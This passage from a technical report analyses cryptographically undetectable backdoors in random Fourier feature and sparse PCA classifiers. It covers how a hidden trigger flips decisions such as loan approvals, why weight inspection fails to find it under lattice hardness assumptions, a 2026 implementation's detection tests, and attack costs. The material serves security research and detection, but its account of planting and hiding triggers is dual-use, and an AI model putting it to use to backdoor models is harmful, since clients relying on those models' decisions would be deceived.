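The k full turns have no effect, the half turn reverses the feature's sign, and δ shifts the angle slightly. Suppose ⟨g, x⟩ + θ = 0.10, so the feature is cos 36° = 0.809. If ⟨g, t⟩ = 7.502, adding t to x increases the angle by seven full turns and 180.72 degrees, and the feature becomes −0.802.

The same happens in every row, so S(x + t) ≈ −S(x), and a refused loan application is approved. This holds for any output weights the trainer fitted. Adding t a second time restores the original answer. Adding a random vector of the same length instead shifts each feature by an unrelated amount, so the new score is unrelated to the old one and the answer changes about half the time.

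### The margin condition

The errors δ can still prevent the answer from changing when the score is close to zero. Suppose that every δ is at most τ in size. Then each feature misses exact reversal by at most 2πτ and, if w has length 1, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

|S(x + t) + S(x)| ≤ 2πτ√m.

With m = 10,000 and τ = 10⁻⁶, the bound is about 0.0006. An input with a score of 0.01 certainly changes class, but one with a score of 0.0001 might not.

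Goldwasser and colleagues therefore assume that training returns output weights of length 1 for which |S(x)| is greater than m⁻ᵃ on every valid input, for some constant a. The trainer then makes τ small enough for the bound to fall below this margin. If a = 1 and m = 10,000, the margin is 0.0001 and τ must be below 1.6 × 10⁻⁷. For d = 1,000, τ = d⁻² is too large, but τ = d⁻³ = 10⁻⁹ is small enough. The noise must be even smaller, say β = 10⁻¹⁰, because all 10,000 rows should fall within τ. At that noise level, the underlying assumption is that nobody can approximate lattice problems even to within a factor of about 10¹³. The trainer therefore needs a stronger assumption when the classifier's margins are thinner.

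The condition cannot hold on a continuous range of inputs that contains both classes, because S is continuous and must pass through zero somewhere between an approved and a refused application. It can hold for digital data, which take finitely many values. Goldwasser and colleagues note that if it holds only for some inputs, the backdoor still works on those, and that Activate could use standard methods for finding adversarial examples on inputs close to the boundary. The proof that the backdoor is hidden does not use the condition, so if the condition fails, the key stops working on some inputs but the backdoor is no easier to detect.

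Goldwasser and colleagues write τ = d⁻ᵇ and require b > a + 10. In *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features*, Collins and colleagues point out that this rule is not properly justified. The proof needs √m · d⁻ᵇ to be smaller than m⁻ᵃ, where m is the number of features, so the right b depends on how m grows with d. The required m is about d·log(d/εη)/ε², where ε is the approximation error and η is the probability of exceeding it. If ε = d⁻⁵, m is greater than d¹¹, and with a = 1 the exponent b has to exceed 16.5. In that case b = 12 satisfies the rule but is too small for the proof. The gap is harmless because the trainer is free to choose a larger b.

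### Why reading the weights does not help

The proof is the reduction already described, in which a solver installs the vectors it has to classify as a network's first layer and returns the detector's verdict as its answer. CLWE adds one step at the start, because its samples are pairs (y, z) and the network needs only vectors. The solver keeps only the vectors y whose z lies close to ½. If z is independent of y, selecting by z does not affect the distribution of y, and the kept vectors are plain Gaussians. If the pairs are CLWE samples, the kept vectors are pancakes. The step discards most pairs but is still practical. If the window around ½ is 0.002 wide, about one pair in 500 survives, so a layer of 10,000 rows requires about 5 million pairs. The trainer, who knows s, can sample the rows from the pancakes directly, without discarding any.

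Every row of the network is one sample of the hard problem, so a network with 10,000 features gives the detector 10,000 samples. Under the CLWE assumption, no polynomial number of samples is enough for the detector to find the backdoor. The backdoor stays hidden even if the detector also sees the training data and the random numbers, because those numbers are the rows and phases it can already read.

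A client can still defeat the backdoor by controlling the randomness. Goldwasser and colleagues list three ways: the client supplies the random numbers, the trainer proves that they were sampled correctly, or several servers, at least one of them honest, generate them jointly. They say these remedies suit a client who is only buying computing power. If the client also relies on the provider's expertise, there is no agreed procedure to check the work against.

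The theorem also assumes that nobody changes the first layer after delivery. Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether this kind of backdoor can survive further training, but it appears fragile. For d = 1,000, t has length 63, so independent errors of only 0.004 in the weights, which themselves have a standard deviation of 1, change ⟨g, t⟩ by about a quarter of a turn. If the bank stores each weight in 8 bits, using 256 evenly spaced values between −4 and 4, the rounding errors are about 0.009 per weight. They change ⟨g, t⟩ by more than half a turn, after which t works no better than a random vector. The signature backdoor, however, survives fine-tuning on ordinary inputs.

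### Hiding a small secret in a large input

With d = D, the trigger has length 2√D, longer than the roughly √D needed for an ordinary adversarial example. To shorten it, the trainer hides the pattern in only d = D^(1/c) input positions, chosen at random. Each row gets a d-dimensional pancake vector in those positions and fresh Gaussian numbers everywhere else. The trigger has the coordinates of γs in the chosen positions and zeros elsewhere, so its inner product with each row is the same as before and the features still reverse.

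Undetectability carries over because anyone can do the padding. Given d-dimensional samples of unknown type, a solver scatters them over D positions, fills the gaps with Gaussian noise, and hands the result to the detector. If the samples were Gaussian, the padded rows are Gaussian too. A detector for the large network therefore solves the d-dimensional problem, and D does not enter into the guarantee. For an input of one million coordinates, the choice of c has these consequences:

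| c | Hidden dimension d | Coordinates the trigger changes | Length of the trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000,000 | all | 2,000 |
| 2 | 1,000 | 0.1% | 63 |
| 3 | 100 | 0.01% | 20 |
| 6 | 10 | 0.001% | 6.3 |

At c = 2, the hidden dimension is above the 512 used in the smaller lattice schemes, and at c = 3 it is far below 512. The theorem holds for every constant c, so it doesn't distinguish between these rows.

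A larger c reduces the number of coordinates that change, but not the size of each change. The trigger has length 2√d spread over d coordinates, so each coordinate moves by about 2 on the scale where the weights have variance 1. That is a large step for this classifier, whose features lose most of their similarity at a distance of about 0.3. Bogdanov and colleagues note that someone without the key can efficiently outdo the key holder.

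### The 2026 implementation

In a study dated September 2026, Collins and colleagues tested whether the construction works in ordinary code. They wrote it in Python with two standard numerical libraries, numpy and scipy, and no cryptographic software. Their main network had D = 64 input coordinates, a hidden dimension of d = 10, and 1,200 features, and they trained it on 6,000 examples. The backdoored model classified 68.8% of clean inputs correctly, compared with 68.4% for a clean model.

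Adding the key changed the model's answer on 86.9% of inputs, and adding a random fake key changed it on 48.9%. The real key fell short of 100% because the pancakes were too thick. The program used the largest tolerance, τ = 1/d = 0.1, that met its target failure rate, so an inner product could be off by a tenth of a turn. Collins and colleagues explain the shortfall with the bound from the margin argument, √m · τ, which is about 3.5 and far too large to give any guarantee.

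A rough estimate of the typical case comes closer to the measurements than that worst-case bound. If the errors are spread evenly between −τ and τ and the score behaves like a sum of many independent terms, the answer changes with probability 1 − arccos(ρ)/π, where ρ = sin(2πτ)/(2πτ). For hidden dimensions d of 5, 10 and 40, this gives 77%, 88% and 97%. With 1,200 features, Collins and colleagues measured 74%, 83–87% and 96%. Neither the bound nor the estimate explains one run at d = 10, where going from 600 to 2,400 features doubled the bound but the rate rose from 86.5% to 96.3%.

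Collins and colleagues then made the pancakes thinner by setting τ = 1/d³ = 0.001. The key now changed 99.8% of answers with their first sampling method and 99.9% with their second, while the fake key still changed about half. The first method draws Gaussian vectors and discards those that miss the pancakes, so it becomes very slow as the pancakes get thinner. For hidden dimensions of 32 or more, it needs 10 to 100 million attempts to fill 1,200 rows. The second method discards nothing because it picks a pancake at random, with the correct probabilities, and then a position inside it.

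Six tests compared the model with Gaussian noise or with a clean model to look for traces of the backdoor. A p-value is the probability that a difference at least as large as the one observed would arise by chance, and a value below 0.05 would have counted as detection.

| Test | What it examines | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Kolmogorov–Smirnov | First-layer weights against a Gaussian | p = 0.394 |
| Shapiro–Wilk | Whether the weights are normally distributed | p = 0.178 |
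| Marchenko–Pastur | Eigenvalues outside the range expected of a random matrix | none |
| Score distribution | Scores on held-out inputs | p = 0.081 |
| Base rate | How often the model predicts each class | p = 0.737 |
| Margin shape | Spread of the model's confidence, after rescaling | p = 0.306 |

None of the six tests detected the backdoor, even with the thinner pancakes. The results show that the program samples what it should and leaves no crude trace, such as weights with the wrong variance, but they are almost no evidence that the backdoor is hard to find. At d = 10, γ² is 40, and the variance along the secret direction differs from 1 by less than 10⁻³⁰⁰. Tests of individual weights or of the rows' overall spread would miss a difference this small on any computer, even if CLWE were easy. A test that multiplied the rows by the right t would detect the backdoor immediately, because all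 the products would lie near half-integers. The theorem is about detectors that search for t, and none of the six tests does this. Whether such a search succeeds in 10 dimensions depends on the known attacks on CLWE.

Collins and colleagues also ran the tests on pairs of clean models to rule out that the tests were too weak. Those comparisons show that the tests rarely raise false alarms, but not that they would detect a real backdoor. Checking that would require a backdoor the tests should detect. With γ = 0.3, for example, nearly all the rows would lie in two layers at about ±1.7 along s, the variance in that direction would be 2.8 instead of 1, and the eigenvalue test should find an outlier.

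In a further experiment, Collins and colleagues varied d from 5 to 40 and D from 64 to 128. They expected detection to become easier as the secret filled more of the input, but found no trend. The proof gives no reason to expect that trend, since it does not depend on D and a larger d makes the hidden problem harder. They state that they chose their sizes for convenience, that these sizes are not evidence of security, and that they did not try detectors that choose queries based on earlier answers.

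They also point to a weakness outside the theorem, which covers the model the client receives but not the record of how people use it. The key holder adds the same t every time, so an operator who logs inputs might notice the same difference recurring between otherwise unrelated records.

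## How well established are learning with errors and its continuous version?

The backdoor in random Fourier features stays hidden only if continuous learning with errors (CLWE) is hard. Bruna and colleagues defined CLWE only in 2020, so it does not yet have a long record of failed attacks. The case for its hardness rests on two older problems, learning with errors (LWE) and finding short vectors in lattices, and on the reductions that connect all three.

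### Noisy equations

Fix a modulus q and a secret list s of n whole numbers between 0 and q − 1. An LWE sample is a pair (a, b), where a is a random list of n such numbers and

b = ⟨a, s⟩ + e mod q

for a small random error e. The search problem is to find s. The decision problem is to tell such pairs from pairs in which b is random. Oded Regev introduced both in 2005.

With n = 2, q = 97 and the secret s = (12, 35), the list a = (41, 7) gives 41·12 + 7·35 = 737, which is 58 modulo 97, and a = (15, 62) gives 22. Ordinary elimination recovers s from these two exact equations. If we add an error of +1 to the first answer and −1 to the second, they become 59 and 21, and elimination returns (42, 95), which is far from the secret. Elimination multiplies the equations by large numbers, which also multiplies the errors until they spread over the whole range from 0 to 96.

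A few more equations still determine the secret. Anyone can try all 9,409 candidates and keep those that miss every answer by at most 1. A wrong candidate passes each equation with probability 3/97, so after five equations almost certainly only the right one is left. The difficulty is purely computational. In the smallest version of ML-KEM, the encryption standard that NIST built on LWE, n is 512 and the entries of the secret lie between −3 and 3, which leaves about 10⁴³³ candidates.

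### Short vectors

A lattice is the set of all points that can be reached by adding and subtracting copies of a few basis vectors. Quanta Magazine's *Celebrated Cryptography Algorithm Gets an Upgrade* (2023) uses the basis (3, 2) and (1, 4) as an example. The shortest non-zero vector in that lattice is (2, −2), the difference of the two. The vectors (17, −12) and (32, −22) generate the same lattice, but there the shortest vector is twice the first minus the second, which is harder to spot. A simple procedure finds the shortest vector at once in two dimensions, but no known algorithm finds it in a feasible time in many hundreds of dimensions when the starting basis vectors are long.

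Cryptography relies on approximate versions of the problem. In GapSVP with factor α, the task is to decide whether the shortest vector in a given lattice has length at most r or more than αr, for a given r. In SIVP, the task is to find n independent lattice vectors that are at most α times longer than necessary. Both become easier as α grows. The Lenstra–Lenstra–Lovász (LLL) algorithm, published in 1982, runs in polynomial time but guarantees only a factor of about 2^(n/2), or about 10¹⁵⁰ for n = 1,000. The best known algorithms take exponential time to achieve polynomial factors such as n², which is one million for the same n.

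### How the reductions work

Regev proved that an efficient LWE solver would give an efficient quantum algorithm for GapSVP and SIVP on every lattice. Bruna and colleagues followed the same plan for CLWE.

Suppose we have a CLWE solver and want short vectors in some lattice L. We start with very long random vectors of L, which are easy to produce, and shorten them in rounds. Each round uses the dual lattice, the set of all vectors whose inner product with every vector of L is an integer.

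1. Take a point t = u + w, where u is an unknown dual vector and w a small unknown offset. For any vector y from L, ⟨y, t⟩ equals ⟨y, u⟩ + ⟨y, w⟩. The first term is a whole number and vanishes modulo 1. The pair (y, ⟨y, t⟩ mod 1) is therefore a CLWE sample with w as its secret, once we add a little Gaussian noise to smooth out the lattice. The solver finds w, and with it the nearest dual vector.
2. A quantum computer uses this ability to find nearest dual vectors to produce new vectors of L.

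The first step shortens the vectors by a factor of γ, and the second lengthens them by a factor of √n. With γ = 2√n, each round halves the length, so about n rounds are enough even if the starting vectors were 2ⁿ times too long. The hardness theorem needs γ ≥ 2√n because with a smaller γ the rounds might make no progress. The rounds stop working when the vectors are within a factor of about n/β of the shortest, because the noise no longer hides the gaps between lattice points.

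Both theorems produce algorithms that need a quantum computer. An ordinary algorithm for CLWE would therefore show only that quantum computers can find short lattice vectors. For someone who already expects this, the theorem gives no reason to think that CLWE is hard for ordinary computers. Peikert removed the quantum step for LWE in 2009, but *A Tutorial Introduction to Lattice-based Cryptography and Homomorphic Encryption* (2022) explains that his proof either starts from a non-standard lattice problem or needs a very large modulus, which weakens the cryptosystem. *Classical Hardness of Learning with Errors* (Brakerski, Langlois and colleagues, 2013) gives a classical reduction with a polynomial modulus, but its lattices have only √n dimensions when the LWE problem has n.

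In *Continuous LWE is as Hard as LWE*, Gupte, Vafa and Vaikuntanathan closed the remaining gap by turning LWE samples directly into CLWE samples. They first replace the secret with one whose entries are all +1 or −1, so its length is known. They then add continuous noise to the integer vectors, which makes them uniform, and replace the uniform vectors with Gaussian ones that agree with them modulo 1. Finally, they apply a random rotation so the secret points in a uniformly random direction.

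| A solver for … | … would solve | By | Computer needed | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LWE | GapSVP, SIVP | Regev, 2005 | Quantum | Noise must be at least of order √n |
| LWE | GapSVP or a variant | Peikert, 2009 | Classical | Very large modulus or non-standard problem |
| LWE | GapSVP | Brakerski and colleagues, 2013 | Classical | Only √n lattice dimensions |
| CLWE | GapSVP, SIVP | Bruna and colleagues, 2020 | Quantum | γ ≥ 2√n, factor about n/β |
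| CLWE | LWE | Gupte and colleagues, 2022 | Classical | CLWE dimension at least 2 log₂ q times larger; noise grows by √n |

Later theorems can therefore assume that CLWE is hard on either basis. For example, *Adaptive Robustness of Hypergrid Johnson-Lindenstrauss* (2025) states that either the quantum hardness of SIVP or the classical hardness of GapSVP is enough.

The losses in these reductions matter at concrete parameter sizes. For a backdoor with a hidden dimension of 1,000, the classical route leads to lattices of dimension √1,000, or about 32, in which a laptop can find the shortest vector almost instantly. The direct route from LWE requires a much larger dimension. Homomorphic encryption commonly uses an LWE dimension of 1,024 with a 27-bit modulus, which designers rate at about 128 bits of security. To inherit that hardness, CLWE would need a dimension of at least 2 × 1,024 × 27 =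 55,296. The reduction also divides the advantage by twice the number of samples. If the trainer's 10,000 features correspond to 5 million CLWE pairs, a detector that is always right yields an LWE solver with an advantage of only one in ten million.

Gupte and colleagues also treat a sparse secret, in which only k of the n coordinates are non-zero, and this suits the backdoor better. The condition becomes roughly k·log₂(n/k) ≥ ℓ·log₂ q, where ℓ is the LWE dimension. For an input of one million coordinates and the same LWE problem, k has to be about 3,400. The trigger would then change 0.34% of the input, compared with 5.5% for a dense secret of 55,296 coordinates. In this proof, unlike in the padding argument, the number of possible positions for the non-zero coordinates adds to the difficulty.

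### What a worst-case reduction is worth

Failed attempts to break a problem are evidence only about the attacks that people tried and the instances they tried them on. A worst-case reduction also rules out a weakness peculiar to random instances, because any method that solved random instances could be used to solve the underlying problem on every lattice, including lattices chosen to be as hard as possible.

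Factoring shows the difference between worst-case and average-case hardness. Half of all large numbers are even, so a random number is a poor choice for a key. RSA users pick products of two large primes because nobody has found a fast method for factoring those, but no theorem shows that this is the right distribution. In the 1990s Miklós Ajtai gave the first such theorem for lattices, and Regev's theorem does the same for LWE with uniformly random lists a. If lattice problems are hard for some lattices, then LWE is hard for almost all random instances, within the limits of the theorem. Because lattice problems also reduce to CLWE, every failure to improve on LLL and its successors counts as evidence that CLWE is hard, even though CLWE is a newer problem.

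The chain of reductions ends at GapSVP and SIVP, whose hardness is only conjectured. The approximation factors behind LWE and CLWE are n or larger, and researchers have proved GapSVP NP-hard only for much smaller factors, such as any constant (under randomized reductions). Aharonov and Regev showed in 2005 that at a factor of √n GapSVP lies in both NP and coNP, meaning that both "yes" and "no" answers have short proofs. If it were NP-hard at that factor or a larger one, NP would equal coNP, which few theorists believe. A proof that P ≠ NP would therefore not show that these problems are hard, and someone could find a fast lattice algorithm without contradicting the rest of complexity theory.

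Reductions also provide little evidence about the security of the schemes in use. Regev's theorem requires errors with a standard deviation of at least about 0.8√n, which is 18 for n = 512. ML-KEM's smallest version uses errors with a standard deviation of about 1.2, because small errors keep messages short and decryption reliable. Its designers chose its size by estimating how much computation known attacks would need. By contrast, the Fourier backdoor's γ meets the condition of the theorem, but nobody has chosen the backdoor's size this way.

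### Where the problem becomes easy

Without noise, CLWE is easy. The algorithm of Bruna and colleagues takes d + 1 samples (yᵢ, zᵢ) and uses LLL to find integers cᵢ, not all zero, that make the vector c₁y₁ + … + c_{d+1}y_{d+1} extremely short. The inner product of this vector with the secret, multiplied by γ, is then less than ½ in absolute value, so reducing it modulo 1 leaves it unchanged. The same combination of the zᵢ therefore gives its exact value, which yields a linear equation in the secret. The secret is determined by d such equations.

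This method fails when there is noise because the numbers cᵢ are extremely large and multiply every error. If the errors are exponentially small, however, the method still works, as Song, Zadik and Bruna showed in 2021. This is why the hardness theorem limits how fast β may shrink.

CLWE also becomes easier when γ is well below √d, because the covariance attack takes time of about exp(γ²). With γ scaled as in Bruna and colleagues, the variance along the secret direction differs from its normal value by about half at γ = 1, which a modest number of samples is enough to detect. At γ = 2 the difference is about 0.02%, and the attack needs tens of millions of samples per dimension. At γ = 3 it needs more than 10²⁰ per dimension. If γ grows like d^0.4, the attack takes time of about exp(d^0.8), which is far more than polynomial but less than the exponential time expected at γ = 2√d from the hardness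 of lattice problems.

Theorists often support a conjecture of this type with a lower bound for statistical queries. An algorithm in this model sees no individual samples and can only ask for the average of a function over the distribution, which it receives with a small error. Most standard methods for learning from data, including many forms of gradient descent, fit the model. Bruna and colleagues proved that such an algorithm needs a superpolynomial number of queries to detect the pancakes, even with very precise answers, and an exponential number when γ is of order √d or more. But the bound depends on how close the layers are, and it holds even without noise, when LLL solves the problem in polynomial time. The bound does not apply to LLL because LLL combines individual samples with exact coefficients, which cannot be done with averages. The bound therefore rules out a large family of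 detectors, but not lattice reduction, which is the most serious threat to the conjecture.

### What attacks cost at real sizes

BKZ is the most important of LLL's stronger descendants. It cuts the basis into overlapping blocks of B vectors and finds a nearly shortest vector in each. A larger B gives a better basis but takes more computation, which designers usually estimate at 2^(0.292B) operations on an ordinary computer. By this estimate, breaking the three versions of ML-KEM takes blocks of about 400, 625 and 880, or roughly 2¹¹⁸, 2¹⁸³ and 2²⁵⁶ operations. Improvements to LLL itself, such as the 2023 algorithm that Quanta Magazine describes, speed up the first stage but hardly affect these figures.

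The Darmstadt SVP challenge, a public contest to find very short vectors in random lattices, shows what people can solve in practice. Ducas, Stevens and van Woerden solved dimension 180 in 2021, in about 52 days on one machine with four graphics processors, and later entries have solved higher dimensions. By the formula above, a block of size 400 would take 2⁶⁴ times as much computation as a block of size 180, or more than 10¹⁸ years on the same machine.

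The challenge has a separate part for LWE, whose smallest instances have dimension 40. In *Benchmarking Attacks on Learning with Errors*, Wenger, Saxena and colleagues (2024) call the Darmstadt challenge the only concrete benchmark and point out that most work on LWE security consists of theoretical estimates, which may miss details that matter in a real attack. Researchers are also testing machine learning attacks, for instance in *NoMod* (2025). In March 2026 XJTLU (2026), a university in Suzhou, announced that its cryptography laboratory had solved a public challenge based on Kyber, the scheme that became ML-KEM, but the standard sizes remain unbroken.

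Many capable people have a reason to try to break LWE. NIST selected Kyber and the signature scheme Dilithium in 2022 after a years-long open competition, and both rest on a variant of LWE. According to *Prepping for post-quantum* (Patton and Schwabe, 2025), lattice-based encryption protected over 35% of the non-automated web traffic that Cloudflare, a large network company, handled in 2025.

### Claimed breaks, 2024 to 2026

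The most serious alarm came in April 2024, when Yilei Chen posted a paper claiming a polynomial-time quantum algorithm for LWE that would also solve GapSVP and SIVP within a factor of about n^4.5. Specialists checked it for eight days before Hongxun Wu and Thomas Vidick independently found an error in a late step. Chen withdrew the claim about LWE but left the paper online in the hope that its techniques would be useful elsewhere, according to his note reproduced in The Quantum Insider's *Scientists Spot Mistake in Proposed PQC-Cracking Algorithm* (2024).

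Chen did not claim to break ML-KEM, whose modulus is only a few thousand times larger than its errors. The Fourier backdoor needs far smaller noise relative to the modulus. With the exponents that Goldwasser and colleagues use, β is below d⁻¹⁰, and the lattice problem behind the proof allows an approximation factor of more than d¹¹. A correct algorithm for factors of n^4.5 would also have solved this much easier problem. The backdoor would then have lost its guarantee against quantum detectors, even though ML-KEM remained unbroken.

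Quantum attacks have since made some progress. At the CRYPTO 2025 conference, Bai, Jangir and colleagues presented a quantum algorithm for the extrapolated dihedral coset problem, a quantum problem whose solution would break LWE. The algorithm runs in quasi-polynomial time, roughly n^(log n), but works only for moduli that are powers of two. It also needs more samples than the reductions from LWE can supply, so it does not break LWE.

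In May 2026 a series of papers that had not been peer reviewed claimed that a quantum computer with about 1,400 error-corrected qubits could break every version of ML-KEM. But cryptographers who assessed the standards that November still treated them as unbroken. In August 2026 Daniel Simon posted another quantum attack. On 15 August the blogger fprox updated *Is Some Lattice-Based Post-Quantum Cryptography Broken?* to say that Simon's paper contained critical errors and that its algorithm does not run in polynomial time.

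On 30 November 2026 the AI company Anthropic published four papers with results that it said came from unreleased versions of its Claude models. The main paper gives a quantum algorithm for problems on structured lattices, which ML-KEM uses to keep its keys small. In the smallest version of ML-KEM, the 512 × 512 table of random numbers consists of four 256 × 256 blocks, each determined by its first row, so 1,024 numbers determine all 262,144. According to Root.cz's *Claude objavil teoretický kvantový útok na mriežkové problémy*, the algorithm runs in quasi-polynomial time if the problem grows in a certain way. The article also reports that Anthropic released a formal version of the main claims in the proof language Lean 4.

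At the sizes in use, the attack is far less efficient than the known ones. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic's AI finds a theoretical way to attack quantum-resistant encryption* (2026) reports that a review group of 21 cryptographers estimated it would need at least a 302-digit number of quantum operations, or about 2¹⁰⁰⁰. NPR's *Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption* (2026) gives the same figure as a number of qubits, which would need more atoms than the observable universe contains. The reviewers expect the attack to improve but do not know by how much. A company's account of its own discovery deserves some caution, but the outside reviewers reached much the same conclusion.

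The algorithm does not apply to CLWE, which has no such structure because the rows of the backdoored layer are independent of one another. According to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Found A Theoretical Weakness In Quantum-Resistant Encryption*, the three companion papers raised Anthropic's confidence in unstructured lattices, while the main result lowered its long-term confidence in structured ones. Vaikuntanathan, an author of both the Fourier backdoor and the reduction from LWE to CLWE, told NPR that attempts to break cryptography with the strongest available tools are what make it trustworthy.

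The result also shows that a worst-case reduction doesn't guarantee security, because the worst-case problems may themselves be tractable. Structured LWE also has such a reduction, from worst-case problems on lattices with the same structure. Wherever the new algorithm applies under the conditions of that theorem, it solves those problems for every such lattice. The theorem would remain true, but its assumption that those problems are hard would be false for quantum computers.

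### How large the 2026 implementation would have to be

In *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features*, Collins and colleagues hid secrets of dimension 5 to 40 in inputs of 64 to 128 coordinates, and they acknowledge that they did not check these sizes against any hardness threshold. Known attacks on LWE allow a rough check. Bruna and colleagues observed that β in CLWE corresponds to the error divided by the modulus in LWE, and γ to the error itself. The ratio γ/β therefore corresponds to the modulus. Gupte and colleagues reduce CLWE with a discrete secret back to LWE, which supports treating the two problems alike.

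The table lists block sizes estimated with the usual LWE formula for the implementation, one of the earlier Fourier backdoor examples, and ML-KEM. "Thick" pancakes have tolerance τ = 1/d, as in the first experiments, and "thin" ones have τ = 1/d³.

| Setting | Dimension the attack faces | Modulus, or γ/β | Relative noise | Block size needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| d = 10, thick, positions known | 10 | 110 | 0.06 | Below 50 |
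| d = 40, thick, positions known | 40 | 880 | 0.014 | About 60 |
| d = 40 among 128 coordinates, thick, positions unknown | 128 | 880 | 0.014 | About 270 |
| d = 40 among 128 coordinates, thin, positions unknown | 128 | 32 million | 0.0000004 | Below 30 |
| d = 1,000, β = 10⁻¹⁰ | 1,000 | 6 × 10¹¹ | 10⁻¹⁰ | About 300 |
| ML-KEM, smallest version | 512 | 3,329 | 0.0004 | About 400 |

The proof of undetectability takes into account only the hidden dimension d. At d = 10 or 40 the hidden problem is easy, so the theorem offers no protection. Contestants in the Darmstadt challenge have solved LWE in dimension 40 with more noise than in the second row.

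Any protection comes from keeping the positions secret. A detector that does not know them can treat all 128 coordinates as part of the secret. With thick pancakes, this leads to a block size of about 270, well above the 180 that took four graphics processors 52 days. In the smaller settings, guessing the positions is feasible. With d = 10 and 64 coordinates, a random choice of 25 positions contains all ten hidden ones about once in 46,000 tries, and each try requires solving a small lattice problem that one computer can handle.

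Thinner pancakes make the key reliable, but they also reduce the noise by a factor of tens of thousands at d = 40. Lattice reduction on an ordinary computer should then recover the secret from the weights whichever positions the trainer chose, even if those positions are hidden.

A trainer who wants a key that is both reliable and hidden therefore needs a much larger secret. With β = 10⁻¹⁰, the same formula gives about 2⁸⁶ operations for a hidden dimension of 1,000, and reaching the 2¹²⁸ that cryptographers usually aim for would take a dimension of about 1,500. At that size, the trigger would change 1% of the values in a colour image of 224 × 224 pixels.

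## How does sparse PCA hide a backdoor, and at which parameters does it stop hiding it?

Goldwasser and colleagues describe a second backdoor that stays hidden even from someone who can read all the weights, and it does not involve lattices. It adds a little extra variance along one sparse direction in the first-layer weights of a ReLU network. Telling such weights from ordinary Gaussian ones is the sparse PCA detection problem. Its difficulty depends on the input dimension d, the number m of first-layer rows, the number k of non-zero coordinates in the hidden direction, and the strength θ of the extra variance. Each added row makes detection easier, whereas under the CLWE assumption a backdoor stays hidden for any polynomial number of rows.

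### A key that raises the average activation

The honest trainer draws m Gaussian rows gᵢ, computes the features ReLU(⟨gᵢ, x⟩), and approves an application if the average feature exceeds a threshold τ. Only τ depends on the data. The dishonest trainer picks a secret unit vector v with k = d^α non-zero coordinates and draws the rows from N(0, I + θvvᵀ). The rows then have variance 1 + θ along v and variance 1 in every perpendicular direction. Anyone who knows v can use the backdoor by adding a multiple λv to an input.

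The trigger works by raising σ, the standard deviation of the mean-zero Gaussian Z that enters each ReLU. The average of ReLU(Z) is σ/√(2π), or about 0.4σ. An input x of length 1 gives σ = 1 and an average feature of about 0.40. If v is nearly perpendicular to x, the triggered input gives σ² = 1 + λ²(1 + θ). With θ = 0.5 and λ = 2, σ² is 7 and the average rises to 1.06. The trigger only raises the average, so the key turns refusals into approvals but not the reverse.

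The proof that the backdoor is hidden uses the same reduction as for the Fourier features, with sparse PCA samples as the rows. Goldwasser and colleagues rely for the hardness of sparse PCA on *Optimal Average-Case Reductions to Sparse PCA* (2019) by Brennan and Bresler, which derives it from the planted clique conjecture.

The numbers from here to the end of the next subsection are this report's own calculations from standard formulas, not results from the papers. The key itself accounts for only part of the jump from 0.40 to 1.06. Any vector of length 2 perpendicular to x raises the average to 0.89, because a longer input makes every active feature larger. If the client rescales each input to length 1, such a vector has no effect on average, but the key still raises the score to 0.47. This is still a decisive change, because with m = 10,000 ordinary inputs differ in score by only about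 0.006.

The trigger is twice as long as the input. With d = 10,000 and k = 100, it moves 100 coordinates by 0.2 each, when a typical coordinate is 0.01. The formal claim requires the trigger's length λ to exceed 1/θ, with θ at most 1, so the trigger is always longer than the input. In practice a shorter one is enough, because any useful threshold lies close to 0.40. With λ = 0.26 the score rises by 0.02, more than three times its usual spread. Someone who has the weights but not the key can get the same rise by moving the input 0.03 along the gradient. Goldwasser and colleagues state that they did not try to optimise the construction, and their proof of undetectability does not depend on the key being useful.

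### Three tests at d = m = 10,000

A network with d = m = 10,000 has 100 million first-layer weights. Suppose one backdoor has k = 10 and θ = 1, another has k = 100 and θ = 0.5, and all non-zero entries of v have the same size.

**Variance of each coordinate.** The detector averages the squared weights in each of the 10,000 columns. In a clean network, these averages lie around 1 with a standard deviation of √(2/m) = 0.014, and the largest is about 4 standard deviations above 1. A hidden coordinate has variance 1 + θ/k. For the first backdoor this is 1.1, which is 7 standard deviations above 1, so the ten hidden coordinates stand out. For the second it is 1.005, which is only 0.35 standard deviations above 1, so the hidden coordinates do not stand out.

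The largest-eigenvalue test computes the covariance matrix of the rows and looks for a direction with too much variance. Pure noise already produces eigenvalues up to (1 + √(d/m))², which is 4 when d = m, according to the Marchenko–Pastur law, which *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* also uses to discuss this test. A hidden direction pushes an eigenvalue past this edge only if θ exceeds √(d/m), here 1. At θ = 2 the eigenvalue would be 4.5, far outside the random fluctuations at the edge, which are only about 0.005. The first backdoor is exactly at the threshold and the second is below it, so neither separates clearly from noise.

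The sum of all squared weights in a clean network is 100,000,000 on average, with a standard deviation of about 14,100. The backdoor adds θm to that average, or 5,000 when θ = 0.5. In general, the shift is θ√(m/(2d)) standard deviations. A detector that flags any network whose sum exceeds the midpoint between the two averages has an advantage of 0.14 against the second backdoor.

| Test | k = 10, θ = 1 | k = 100, θ = 0.5 |
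|---|---|---|
| Variance of each coordinate | 7.1 standard deviations: found | 0.35 standard deviations: hidden |
| Largest eigenvalue | At the limit: no clear separation | Below the limit: hidden |
| Sum of all squared weights | Advantage 0.28 | Advantage 0.14 |

The trainer could defeat the last test by shrinking all the weights slightly so that the sum has the expected value. A detector that instead used the squared inner products between pairs of rows would still have an advantage of about 0.05.

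Adding rows also exposes the second backdoor, which the eigenvalue test finds once m exceeds d/θ² = 40,000. Using fewer rows hides it better but widens the spread of scores on ordinary inputs. With m = 100, the advantage of the sum test falls to 0.014, but the spread grows from 0.006 to 0.06. The 0.07 that the key adds to the scores of rescaled inputs would then often fail to change the answer.

A detector with unlimited time could measure the variance along every direction that has 100 equal non-zero entries. There are more than 10²⁷¹ of these, and in clean weights the largest variance among them would be at most about 1.59. The search would therefore find a hidden direction with θ well above 0.6, while an eigenvalue computation can find one with θ clearly above 1 in minutes. At this size, the hardness assumption is needed mainly for θ between about 0.6 and 1. Below that range, the search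 fails too, and the lack of data is the backdoor's main protection. The range widens as the network grows.

### What the lemma allows

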